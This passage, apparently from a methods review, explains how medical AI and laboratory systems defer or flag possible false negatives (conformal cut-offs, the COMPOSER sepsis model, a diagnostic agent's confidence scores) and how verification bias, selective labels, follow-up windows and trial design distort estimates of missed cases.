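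Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC with five commercial programs that read chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using data from 23,954 people in Dhaka. It improved the specificity of three programs by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points with similar sensitivity, but did not improve the two best. To find out why, the researchers let CoDoC defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores and train on the test cases themselves, but it still gained almost nothing. These two programs' scores contained too little information about when a radiologist would do better, so more training data would not have helped.

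All these results come from simulations on past cases, so no clinician received a deferred case. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025) describes a later system that divides CT scans between a model and a radiologist to grade liver scarring. The radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, and the model was better at recognising early scarring. Dividing the scans reduced the number a radiologist needed to assess by 74% to 92%.

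### Ruling out disease with a limit on missed cases

Conformal prediction instead starts from the share of diseased patients that a hospital is willing to miss and converts it into a cut-off score. It works even if the model's scores are not calibrated.

Suppose a hospital has scores for 99 patients known to have the disease, whose data the developers did not use in training. It rules out disease in a new patient only if the new score is below the fifth-lowest of these. If a new diseased patient resembles the other 99, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, and it falls below the cut-off only if it takes one of the five lowest. The hospital wrongly rules out at most 5% of such patients on average.

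*Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives the general formula. Adapted to this task, the formula sets the cut-off at the kth-lowest score among n diseased patients, where k is α × (n + 1) rounded down and α is the acceptable miss rate. A 5% limit therefore requires at least 19 diseased patients. The formula assumes that the old and new patients are exchangeable, meaning that only chance determines which of them came first.

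*Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (2021), which draws on interviews with radiologists, suggests stroke care as a use. Before giving a clot-dissolving drug, doctors have to rule out bleeding in the brain, which the drug would worsen. The paper adds that hospitals would have to keep reviewing their cut-offs as the disease becomes more or less common. A change in prevalence alone would change the chance that a patient with a low score has the disease, but it would not affect the 5% limit in the example, because the hospital sets the cut-off using only diseased patients.

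*Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (Jessica, 2024) warns that the guarantee is easy to misread. It holds on average across all the sets of 99 patients that the hospital might have drawn. With any one set, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 10%, and it would exceed 5% for about 44% of sets.

The limit also applies only to the average, so the miss rate in a subgroup can exceed it. If the cut-off misses 1% of patients with obvious disease and 21% of those with subtle disease, and one diseased patient in five has the subtle form, the average is 5%. A hospital can set a separate cut-off for each group, but it needs diseased patients from each group to do so. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) applies this approach to programs that outline structures on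 scans, limiting the share of outlining errors that get no warning.

The 5% miss rate also doesn't give an individual patient's risk, which depends on prevalence. Suppose 60% of healthy people fall below the cut-off. At 1% prevalence, about 0.08% of the patients below the cut-off have the disease. With the same miss rate at 30% prevalence, the figure is 3.4%, more than forty times as high.

For a service concerned with false negatives, the choice of the 99 patients is the weakest point. If all of them were diagnosed by the usual test, the guarantee does not cover the cases the test misses, which may have much lower scores.

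Some papers apply the same method to parts of an image. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) keeps the average share of tumour pixels that a program misses to at most 10%. The program could meet that limit by missing a tenth of every tumour, or by missing one tumour in ten entirely.

*Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment* (Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues, 2024) applied a related method to head CT scans at Massachusetts General Hospital. A model scores each scan for major abnormalities such as bleeding or a tumour, and two cut-offs divide the scans into low-risk, uncertain and high-risk groups. The method sets a minimum for the negative predictive value in the low-risk group and for the positive predictive value (the share of positives that are correct) in the high-risk group, but it does not limit the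 share of abnormal scans it misses. With targets of 95% and 90%, it left 14% of scans uncertain and produced 8 false positives, compared with 233 for a single cut-off with the same 95% target.

The researchers had set the cut-offs using labels from routine radiology reports. When they tested the method on 827 scans that a senior neuroradiologist had carefully labelled, it missed its 95% target. Only 87% to 94% of the low-risk scans were normal, depending on how the researchers combined the scores of the separate slices. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute the shortfall to abnormalities missing from the routine labels. The guarantee is mathematically sound but applies only to disease recorded in those labels.

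A 95% target would also be far too lax for a rare disease, since at 1% prevalence even random results reach 99%. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of low-risk patients have the disease, a hospital would need to check about 300 of them and find no cases.

Errors can also be concentrated among the patients for whom a system gives a firm answer. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* (2026) tests methods for identifying brain tumours with a mutation in the IDH gene. Standard conformal prediction was wrong in 9.6% of the tumours it selected as mutated, above the 5% limit, because its guarantee applies to all patients together. The lab's method, StratCP, applies the limit to the selected patients and was wrong in 4.6%. It then recalibrates its output for the remaining patients, using only past cases that it would also have deferred. In a system for ruling out disease, the selected patients would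 be those sent home with a negative result.

### Missed cases that do not look uncertain

Abstention has a limit that no choice of cut-off removes. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier assesses 10,000 patients.

| Stated probability | Patients | Patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 90 |
| 10% | 600 | 60 |
| 50% | 300 | 150 |
| 95% | 100 | 95 |

Deferring the 300 patients at 50% sends 150 diseased people to a clinician. Deferring the 600 at 10% as well adds another 60. But 90 diseased people remain in the group at 1%, and because their scores don't distinguish them from the 8,910 healthy people there, deferring them all would mean deferring all 9,000. Entropy for these patients is only 8% of its maximum, so a system that defers uncertain cases would treat them as clear negatives.

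Better calibration can't help, because the 1% estimate is already correct. With a retest threshold of 1.3%, not retesting this group is the right decision given the information available to the classifier. Finding more of the 90 requires new information. If the patients' symptoms divided the 9,000 into 1,000 people with a 5% probability and 8,000 with 0.5%, a hospital could retest the 1,000 and reach 50 of the 90.

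Another kind of false negative occurs when the stated 1% is badly wrong for a particular patient, perhaps because of an unusual scanner or a missing blood test. Two common ways to detect this are to train an ensemble of networks and look for disagreement between them, or to check whether the patient's data resemble the training data, which is called out-of-distribution detection.

In both of Liu and colleagues' X-ray tasks, all 50 networks in the ensemble chose the same diagnosis for every patient, and many of those diagnoses were wrong. In the task based on hospital records, they all agreed on 86% of patients, so deferring only when the networks disagreed could raise the F1 score from 0.70 to no more than 0.73. Networks trained on the same records tend to learn the same mistakes, including mistakes caused by missed cases being recorded as healthy.

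### A sepsis model that returns "indeterminate"

COMPOSER is a hospital system that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from vital signs, laboratory results and other records. It includes an out-of-distribution check. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, developed and tested it on data from 515,720 patients in intensive care units and emergency departments.

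COMPOSER first converts a patient's record into a shorter numerical summary designed to depend less on missing data and local habits. It compares this summary with two stored collections, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without. If the summary resembles neither closely enough, COMPOSER returns "indeterminate". Otherwise, a final network calculates the risk. The "indeterminate" result can prevent one kind of false reassurance, in which a patient gets a low score mainly because staff have not yet done the relevant tests.

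COMPOSER, which makes repeated predictions for each patient, returned "indeterminate" for about 20% of predictions for patients without sepsis and 8% for patients with it. The label therefore lowers the odds of sepsis to about 0.4 times their previous value, and would be worse at flagging missed sepsis than selecting predictions at random. It was meant to prevent false alarms, and at a second hospital COMPOSER raised 78% to 85% fewer of them than an ordinary neural network. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low-risk one. They suggest separating indeterminate cases by risk score and by how much data is missing, so that the system could recommend extra laboratory tests for some of them.

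In December 2022, two emergency departments in San Diego began using COMPOSER to send alerts to nurses. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before the launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after it. Hospital mortality fell from 10.3% to 9.5%. A statistical model of earlier trends predicted a mortality of 11.4% without COMPOSER, so the paper reports a reduction of 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5).

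More than half of that reduction depends on the prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. The simple difference is 0.8 points, which could be due to chance with this many patients. Mortality fell significantly at one department but did not change significantly at the other. Both used COMPOSER, so there was no comparison group from the same months.

The number of sepsis patients rose from 7.2 to 7.9 a day after the launch. The later period ran from December to April, so winter infections may explain the rise. The alerts may also have led staff to recognise milder cases, which would have lowered average mortality even if nobody's treatment improved. However, the patients' recorded severity was similar in the two periods, which counts against this second explanation. The study included only patients with sepsis, so it could not detect harm to other patients from unnecessary antibiotics.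 It also tested the alerts as a whole, so it does not show whether the "indeterminate" label helped anyone.

In a newer version, described in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025), a language model examines cases where COMPOSER's score falls in a high-uncertainty range. It considers 19 possible diagnoses, including sepsis and conditions that resemble it. This adds information where the first model is weak, but the language model never examines patients with sepsis whose scores fall below that range.

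### Confidence in a diagnostic agent's answer

Language models can also run a whole diagnostic work-up, choosing tests one after another and then naming a disease. Researchers can measure confidence in the diagnosis by asking the model for a probability, reading the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers, or repeating the work-up to see how often the diagnoses agree.

In November 2026, Bao, Wu and colleagues compared two of these approaches on the records of 546 emergency admissions in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*. Their agent, Decision2Care, uses a model that assigns a probability to each option on a list, such as the available tests. Fixed rules turn the probabilities into actions, and the agent writes no text. After the work-up, the researchers asked the model whether the proposed diagnosis was the main diagnosis of the admission, and used the probability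 of "yes" as the confidence score.

Decision2Care was wrong in 71 of the 546 cases. The researchers chose a cut-off of 0.70 to keep about half the cases and pass the rest to a clinician.

| | Cases | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept (confidence of 0.70 or more) | 269 | 265 | 4 |
| Passed to a clinician | 277 | 210 | 67 |

The agent kept 269 cases (49%) and got 98.5% of them right. Much of this result came from appendicitis, which accounted for 130 of the kept cases, all of them correct. Among the other eleven diseases, the agent kept only 139 of 398 cases and got 4 of those (2.9%) wrong.

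The researchers also ran a text-writing agent called MIRA-v2 five times on each case and measured how closely the five diagnoses agreed. Among the 269 cases with the closest agreement, the agent made 9 errors with the language model GPT-OSS-120B, 5 with GLM-5 and 3 with Claude Sonnet 5. Agreement was about as useful as Decision2Care's single question, but running all the cases five times cost between $103 and $399, compared with $1.31 for Decision2Care. A model that makes the same mistake in all five runs will also still appear certain.

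In each of Decision2Care's four confident errors, a single imaging report had raised the confidence score, from a range of 0.23–0.47 to 0.72–0.85. For example, an ultrasound report described findings "compatible with acute cholecystitis", an inflamed gallbladder, in a patient whose recorded diagnosis was pancreatitis. The agent had not ordered the pancreatic enzyme test. When the researchers added the result, the diagnosis stayed wrong but confidence fell to 0.62, low enough to send the case to a clinician. When they removed the imaging report in the other three cases, the agent reached the correct diagnosis. One of those three errors may come from labelling, because the agent named the bleeding that a scan showed after gallbladder surgery, while the hospital had recorded the gallbladder disease that led to the operation.

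Bao and colleagues also tested the agent on falsely normal results by replacing the imaging and laboratory findings that confirmed each disease with normal ones. Accuracy fell to 22%. The agent handed over about 99% of its wrong diagnoses, but only because it handed over nearly every case. It kept only about 23 cases per run, and 16% of those were wrong.

The researchers evaluated the confidence score only as a ranking and note that a hospital would have to check its calibration before use. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* found overconfidence in general-purpose models, which is a good reason to check. The researchers' own study also has little bearing on the 90 diseased people in the group at 1%, because all its patients had been admitted with one of twelve acute diseases. The agent had to identify each patient's disease, not find the few sick people among thousands with negative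 results.

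## Evaluating a flag when most negatives are never checked

A hospital with a flagging model usually retests the patients the model flags and sends everyone else home. It then knows how many flags were right, but not how many missed cases went unflagged.

Suppose 10,000 people test negative and 100 of them have the disease. The model flags 500 people, and an accurate retest finds the disease in 40 of them, so the hospital can correctly report a yield of 8%. The hospital may also want to know the flag's sensitivity, the share of all missed cases that the model flags. The true sensitivity is 40%, because the model flagged 40 of the 100 missed cases, but the hospital would calculate 100% from its records, which contain only the 40 cases that the retest found.

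### Auditing a random sample

The most direct solution is to retest some of the unflagged patients, chosen at random. The 9,500 unflagged patients include 60 missed cases, so an audit of 10% of them should find about 6. Each audited patient represents ten unflagged ones, so 6 cases imply 60:

sensitivity = a ÷ (a + c × N ÷ m) = 40 ÷ (40 + 6 × 9,500 ÷ 950) = 40%

Here a is the number of missed cases among flagged patients, c is the number the audit finds, N is the number of unflagged patients, and m is the number audited. Mistakenly pooling the results without the weight N ÷ m would give 40 flagged cases out of 46, a sensitivity of 87%.

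Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, set out this method for algorithms that search hospital records for a disease, using a clinician's review of the patient's chart as the check. They also show how to calculate the uncertainty. The standard error of the estimated number of unflagged missed cases is

N × √[(1 − m/N) × q(1 − q) ÷ (m − 1)]

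where q is the share of audited patients who have the disease. In the example it is 23, which is large for an estimate of 60. The next table applies their method to audits of different sizes, assuming that each finds exactly the expected number of cases.

| Unflagged patients audited | Missed cases found | 95% interval for the flag's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 950 (10%) | 6 | 24% to 59% |
| 2,375 (25%) | 15 | 30% to 51% |
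| 4,750 (50%) | 30 | 34% to 46% |

An audit may not find the expected number of cases. About 95% of audits of 950 patients would find between 2 and 10. Finding 2 would give an estimated sensitivity of 67%, and finding 10 would give 29%.

A hospital can estimate missed cases more precisely by auditing more of the patients who scored just below the cut-off, if it weights each group separately. In simulations by Tang and colleagues, this helped when missed cases were concentrated in certain risk groups, but did little when the risk score was weak. The gain can be modest even with a good score. Suppose 36 of the 60 missed cases are among 1,500 of the unflagged patients. Taking a third of the audit from this group, instead of the sixth expected in a simple random sample, reduces the standard error from 23 to 20.

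Small audits are common because checking takes up experts' time. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* describes a triage step that passed only worrying conversations to specialists. To estimate what the triage had missed, two neurologists reviewed 100 random conversations that it had classed as adequate, which was as many as they had time for. Even if an audit of 100 finds no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as 3.6%, which would mean about 340 missed cases among 9,500 unflagged patients.

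### Correcting for verification bias

Researchers often can't audit negatives at random, because no hospital will catheterize the hearts of 950 apparently healthy people to evaluate a model. They have to use the negatives that doctors checked for other reasons, and the resulting distortion is called verification bias.

In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer.

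| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Doctors biopsied 75 of the 100 people with abnormal scans but only 40 of the 400 with normal scans. They found 50 cancers in the first group and 5 in the second, so among people who had a biopsy, the scan's sensitivity was 50 out of 55, or 91%. The standard correction, by Begg and Greenes, assumes that unchecked people have the same disease rate as checked people with the same test result. Under that assumption, about 67 of the 100 people with abnormal scans and 50 of the 400 with normal scans have cancer, so the corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

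This is the same weighting as in the random audit, but random selection makes the assumption true, while a doctor's choice usually doesn't. Suppose doctors chose the 40 people they biopsied after a normal scan because they had a lump or a family history, and only 1% of the other 360 have cancer. Then about 9 people with normal scans have cancer instead of 50, and the true sensitivity is 89%, so the uncorrected figure was nearly right and the correction made it much worse.

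Newer methods rest on the same assumption. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, introduced two methods that performed about as well as the established ones in simulations where verification depended only on the test result. If doctors recorded why they ordered each biopsy, an analyst could apply the correction separately to people with and without a lump, but could not correct for reasons the doctors didn't record.

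The correction can make a large difference. In *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, which covers a needle test for breast cancer, the correction lowered the estimated sensitivity from 97% to 86%.

The corrected estimate is also very sensitive to chance. In Cronin and Vickers's example, the corrected sensitivity would be 77% if the 40 biopsies had found 2 cancers instead of 5, 87% if they had found 1, and 100% if they had found none. They cite a published study of a test for cervical cancer that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it had found no false negatives. One false negative would have reduced that to 70%. They also simulated studies of 5,000 people, 10% of whom had the definitive test. The true AUC was 0.75, and the corrected AUC mostly fell between 0.58 and 0.86, which is about as precise as a study of 100 people who all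 had the definitive test.

Even a few unchecked negatives can matter when the disease is uncommon. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* evaluates a program that looks for diabetic eye disease. Among 1,051 patients, it detected all 25 known cases that needed referral. Another 15 patients with negative results had no complete reference examination, and leaving them out gives a sensitivity of 100%. If 3 of them needed referral, the sensitivity would be 89%. If all 15 did, which is very unlikely, it would be 62.5%.

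### When doctors decide who gets a label

Verification bias also affects training. A model can learn only from patients whose disease status is known, and doctors decide which patients to test. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It can exaggerate a model's accuracy and, worse, cause the model to learn a relationship that is reversed among untested patients.

Suppose 2,000 people come to an emergency department with possible heart disease. Half have an abnormal electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and 25% of these have blocked arteries. The other half have a normal ECG, and 4% of them have blockages that an ECG can't show. Doctors send 80% of the first group for catheterisation, an invasive test of the heart's arteries. In the second group, they rely on symptoms and blood tests, and send 36 of the 40 people with blockages and 48 of the 960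 without.

| | Tested | Blockages among them | Untested | Blockages among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal ECG | 800 | 200 (25%) | 200 | 50 (25%) |
| Normal ECG | 84 | 36 (43%) | 916 | 4 (0.4%) |

A model trained only on the ECGs of tested patients will learn to associate a normal ECG with higher risk. A hospital using it to look for missed disease among untested patients would flag the 916 people whose actual risk is 0.4% before the 200 people whose actual risk is 25%.

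Something similar seems to happen with real data. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three ECG models on catheterised emergency patients to predict who would get a stent or bypass surgery. The models had AUCs of 0.74 to 0.77 among such patients. On 65,854 emergency visits with neither catheterisation nor a stress test, their AUCs for predicting death or another major cardiac event within 30 days were 0.38 to 0.48, worse than guessing.

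Those two sets of figures measure different outcomes, and a major event is an imperfect sign of a missed blockage. Events followed 12.7% of the untested visits, and many probably had other causes. But models trained on heart attacks that usually show on an ECG predicted the same events fairly well, with AUCs of 0.68 to 0.71. A model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, had an AUC of 0.31. The event rate was 34% in the tenth of untested patients it scored lowest and 6% in the tenth it scored highest. The outcome measure alone therefore can't explain the reversal.

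In simulations by Schubert and colleagues, reweighting the tested patients by how likely their ECG was to lead to a test did not fix the problem. Reweighting worked only when it also used the information that had prompted doctors to test, which was not in the model's input. They recommend training on forms of disease that are detectable from the model's input, and evaluating the model on untested patients wherever possible.

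Mullainathan and Obermeyer faced the same difficulty in *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), a study of whether doctors test the right emergency patients for heart attack. Their model gave some untested patients a high risk, but that alone did not prove the doctors wrong, because they may have seen something reassuring that was not in the data. The researchers therefore checked what happened to these patients and found that many later had serious heart problems or died. They also compared shifts whose staff tested more with shifts whose staff tested less, and the results supported the conclusion that doctors were leaving high-risk patients untested.

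Using a flagging model adds to the problem because deployed models affect the data hospitals collect afterwards, as *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates (2022)* points out.

### Retesting only the disagreements

Microbiologists faced a version of this problem when they compared new tests with older, imperfect ones. If the two tests gave different results for a sample, the laboratory ran a third test and accepted its result. Otherwise, it assumed that both tests were right. This practice is called discrepant analysis, or discrepant resolution.

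The US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, gives an example with 220 people in its guidance on diagnostic tests.

| New test | Older test | People | Actually have the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 |

The third test settles the nine disagreements, and the new test is right in eight. In the revised results, the new test detects 45 of 46 positives, or 98%. Its true sensitivity is only 44 of 51, or 86%, mainly because both tests missed the same 6 people and nobody checked them. The revision can only increase agreement, because nobody rechecks the results on which the tests agree. The FDA notes that even settling the disagreements by coin toss would make the new test look better.

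A flag is also a disagreement between the first test, which was negative, and the model, whose output suggests disease. A hospital that retests only flagged patients is doing discrepant analysis, and the patients whom both the test and the model missed correspond to the 6.

Some studies still revise their accuracy figures after extra testing of discrepant samples. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports that agreement on positive results rose to 95.3% after such testing. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* also describes further tests on discrepant samples but leaves the original accuracy figures unchanged.

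The remedy is again to check some of the agreements. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) works through a hypothetical study of 3,000 specimens, in which a new test's sensitivity appears to be 90% when judged against an imperfect reference. Using a perfect method to test 200 specimens from each of the four combinations of results gives an estimate of 95.6%. This takes 800 perfect tests, while a simple study with the same precision would need about 1,450.

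### When the reference standard is wrong

Few reference standards are perfect, and even a small error rate can greatly distort an audit's estimates. Suppose the retest in the first example finds every case but has a specificity of 99%. Among the 944 healthy people in the audit, it wrongly finds disease in about 9. After weighting, these errors count as more than 90 missed cases. The flag's estimated sensitivity falls from 40% to 22%, even though the retest's 5 or so false positives among flagged patients are counted as successes for the flag. A hospital should therefore confirm every positive result in an audit with a second method.

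The error can go the other way if the retest tends to miss the same cases as the flag. If it finds all 40 flagged cases but only half of the 60 unflagged ones, the flag's sensitivity appears to be 57% instead of 40%. Hawkins and colleagues point out more generally that errors in the reference can make a test look better or worse than it is, depending on which patients they affect.

If no accurate reference exists, statisticians can fit a latent class model, which estimates the unknown true disease status from the pattern of results across several tests. The FDA warns that different latent class models can fit the same data equally well but give very different accuracy estimates, so it recommends reporting results under a range of assumptions.

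### Waiting to see who becomes ill

The cheapest way to check unflagged patients is to track their later diagnoses. A cancer diagnosed between screenings or an admission for a heart attack soon after discharge suggests that an earlier negative was wrong. This follow-up covers both flagged and unflagged patients and requires no extra tests.

The result depends on how long the researchers wait. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people with negative screens had a tumour when they were screened. Some of these tumours cause symptoms quickly and others slowly, while new tumours start growing in other people.

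| Time since the negative screen | Diagnosed tumours that were present at screening | Diagnosed tumours that started later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| 2 years | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| 3 years | 90 | 75 | 165 |

After one year, nearly all the diagnoses are false negatives, but the count includes fewer than half of the missed tumours. After two years, the total of 100 is correct, but only because the 30 new tumours it includes offset 30 missed ones that have yet to appear. After three years, almost half of the diagnoses are new disease. The best window depends on how fast the disease develops. The Chicago researchers used a week for COVID-19, while studies of breast screening use a year or more. In Kelly and colleagues' mammography study, the longer window greatly lowered the program's apparent sensitivity.

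Researchers can better distinguish missed disease from new disease by re-examining the old images, as the reviews of interval cancers did, or by reporting results for several follow-up windows, but neither method fully separates the two. Some missed disease also never appears in follow-up records because the patient recovers, moves away or dies of something else.

Follow-up has another weakness once doctors act on the flags. If an MRI scan finds a flagged woman's tumour in March, that tumour can't be diagnosed as an interval cancer in November. Flagged women then have few interval cancers, and a naive analyst would conclude that the model had flagged the wrong people. The flagged group also gets more tests, so doctors find more disease there, including some that would otherwise never have been noticed. Follow-up is a fair test of the model only while nobody acts on its flags, or in a control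 group where the flags are ignored.

### From a good ranking to fewer deaths

A model can rank patients well without benefiting them. Evaluations use five main endpoints, listed here from weakest to strongest evidence of benefit.

| Endpoint | What researchers need | Why a good result may not mean patients benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy (AUC) | The true status of a representative sample | The retest may miss the same cases |
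| Yield | Retest results for flagged patients | Doctors might have found the same cases soon anyway |
| Extra cases found | A comparison group | Earlier or additional diagnoses may not improve health |
| Fewer late diagnoses | A comparison group and follow-up | Treatment may work no better at the earlier stage |
| Fewer deaths | Large groups and long follow-up | Retests and treatment may still cause harm that does not kill |

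Net benefit, described earlier, combines yield with the burden of false alarms, but it assumes the value of finding a case. Only the last two endpoints measure that value.

Extra diagnoses are weak evidence that a flag helps patients, partly because of lead time, the interval by which a test brings a diagnosis forward. Suppose a man would develop symptoms and be diagnosed with cancer at 67, then die of it at 70. If a retest finds the cancer at 64 and he still dies at 70, his survival after diagnosis doubles from three years to six, but he lives no longer and spends three more years as a cancer patient.

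Overdiagnosis is the detection of disease that would never have caused symptoms or death. Some tumours grow so slowly that the patient dies of something else first. Treating such a tumour can only do harm, but each one counts as an extra case found, and these patients' high survival rate makes the programme look effective.

A trial with long follow-up can distinguish early diagnosis from overdiagnosis. Suppose doctors find 40 cancers in the retested group and 25 in an equally large control group by the end of the first year. If the extra 15 are early diagnoses, the control group will catch up as its own cancers cause symptoms. If the retested group still has 10 more cancers many years after the retests stopped, about 10 of its cancers were probably overdiagnosed.

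Researchers also have to count late-stage cancers per person in the trial, not as a share of all cancers. If a control group has 100 cancers and 50 are late, the share is 50%. Adding 50 harmless early cancers lowers the share to 33% without preventing any late ones.

A recent trial of Galleri, a blood test that looks for signs of many cancers in one sample, illustrates the gap between detection and benefit. The NHS-Galleri trial randomised about 142,000 people aged 50 to 77 in England, took blood from all of them in three yearly rounds, and ran the test for only half. The main goal was to reduce the number of cancers diagnosed at stage III or IV, when the disease has usually spread beyond where it started. *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* reports that the test did not significantly reduce that number across the 12 cancer types chosen in advance.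 Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Grail multicancer early detection test*, dates the main results to 22 September 2026.

In the trial, adding the test to the usual screening programmes quadrupled the number of cancers found by screening, and diagnoses at stage I or II rose by 16%. Stage IV diagnoses among the 12 cancer types were 9% lower in the first round, 22% lower in the second and 26% lower in the third. But stage III diagnoses rose, especially in the first round. Some of these may be cancers that would otherwise have reached stage IV, which would be a benefit that the main endpoint can't measure. Others may have counterparts in the control group that doctors have yet to diagnose. The researchers plan to repeat the analysis with another 12 months of data, which should help to distinguish between these explanations. They also plan to look at deaths in a few years.

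Even a clear fall in late-stage cancers would have been a poor guide to the number of lives saved. Before the results came out, Etzioni, Gogebakan and colleagues simulated the trial under a range of assumptions in *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points*. In the simulations, late-stage cancers fell by 6% to 23% over three years, but cancer deaths fell by only 6% to 9% over five. Bowel cancer contributed most to the fall in late-stage cancers, while lung cancer contributed most to the fall in deaths.

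### Which study answers which question

| Design | Question it can answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Does the model rank current patients correctly, with accurate probabilities? | Nobody acts on the flags, so any benefit stays unknown |
| Before-and-after comparison | Did outcomes change when the hospital started using flags? | Something else may have changed too |
| Randomising all patients | Does the whole system improve outcomes for everyone tested? | It needs very large numbers |
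| Randomising only flagged patients | Does acting on a flag help the person flagged? | It gives no information about unflagged patients |

In silent running, the model scores every patient but the hospital hides the scores from staff. Kelly and colleagues used silent running at 12 London sites and found badly placed cut-offs before they could affect anyone. A silent period is also the last chance to collect outcomes that the flags have not influenced.

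A before-and-after study is easier to run than a trial, but its result can depend heavily on assumptions about earlier trends, as the COMPOSER sepsis study shows. Weaker designs may also give more favourable results. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools studies of cancer detection with and without AI. Detection was 22% higher with AI in the non-randomised studies (95% interval 8% to 37% higher). In studies that were randomised or compared both methods on the same women, it was 13% higher (17% lower to 55% higher). Only the non-randomised studies show a clear increase, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference between the two groups could be chance.

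A trial that randomises only flagged patients can be much smaller than one that randomises everyone with a negative result. In the earlier example of 10,000 negatives, assume that every missed case would lead to a late diagnosis without retesting, and that retesting prevents half of the late diagnoses among flagged patients. If everyone is randomised, retesting lowers the rate of late diagnosis only from 1.0% to 0.8%, because most patients in both groups are never flagged. Detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 35,000 people per group. Among flagged patients alone, the rate falls from 8% to 4%, which takes about 550 people per group to detect. The hospital would need to score about 22,000 negatives to find those 1,100 patients, less than a third of the 70,000 in the larger trial.

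ScreenTrustMRI randomised only women with high scores. MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI-supported mammogram reading, randomised all participants, which is necessary when a system changes how radiologists read everyone's images. A flag could also affect the care of unflagged patients if doctors took its absence as reassurance and stopped acting on their own suspicions. A trial limited to flagged patients would not detect that harm.

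If control patients in a trial of flagged patients know about their flags, some will arrange a retest elsewhere, which will shrink the difference between the groups. Hiding the flags avoids this, but the hospital then knowingly withholds a warning, which is easier to justify while the benefit of a retest is uncertain. If the hospital also offers the retest to a random sample of unflagged patients during the trial, it can estimate the flag's sensitivity as well as how much flagged patients gain from a retest.

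## Laboratory tests: choosing which negative samples to run again

Long before machine learning, laboratories had rules for deciding which results to retest. The most common are grey zones, delta checks and reflex testing, each of which misses many false negatives.

### Grey zones, delta checks and reflex testing

A grey zone is a range of values around a test's cut-off in which the laboratory reports neither a positive nor a negative. The standard COVID-19 swab test copies viral genetic material in repeated cycles until there is enough to detect, so a sample with less virus needs more cycles. On one assay used at Northwestern Memorial Hospital in Chicago in spring 2020, a sample was positive if virus was detected within 35 cycles and indeterminate if it took between 35 and 40. Zhu, Creagh and colleagues (2021), in *The value of repeat patient testing for SARS-CoV-2*, followed 84 patients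 whose first result was indeterminate or invalid. A second test gave 80 of them a definite answer, and 13 (15%) were positive, about twice the share among patients whose first result was negative. A grey zone catches only samples near the cut-off, so an infected patient whose swab picked up no virus still gets a clear negative.

A delta check compares a result with the same patient's previous one and alerts staff if the difference exceeds a set limit. Laboratories use it mainly to catch mislabelled tubes, or "wrong blood in tube" errors, which can give a sick patient a healthy person's results. It doesn't work on a patient's first sample, and it raises many false alarms because illness and treatment also change the blood. It also misses any false negative that matches the previous result, such as when a healthy patient tests negative on Monday and tests negative again on Wednesday despite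 a new infection.

In reflex testing, the laboratory automatically runs a second test on the same sample when the first result meets a set condition. For instance, an abnormal level of thyroid-stimulating hormone can trigger a test of thyroid hormones. The trigger is usually an abnormal result, so a false negative on the first test means the laboratory doesn't run the second.

Simple rules also work poorly when the decision depends on several results at once. *Using Machine Learning to Develop Smart Reflex Testing Protocols* (McDermott, Dighe and colleagues, 2023) examines when a blood count should lead to a test for ferritin, which measures iron stores. It uses 288,427 outpatient blood counts from Massachusetts General Hospital. The most sensitive rule in the study, based on small red cells or a low red cell volume, picked out 51% of the cases in which doctors had ordered ferritin, with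 a specificity of 63%. At the same specificity, a machine learning model picked out about 69%.

That model learned to predict which tests doctors order. Its probabilities were well calibrated, but a 50% prediction means that doctors test half of such patients, not that half of them lack iron. Like any model trained on doctors' decisions, it repeats their consistent oversights, but it can still catch occasional ones. When a pathologist reviewed 40 of the strongest disagreements between the model and the doctors, the model's choice was often better.

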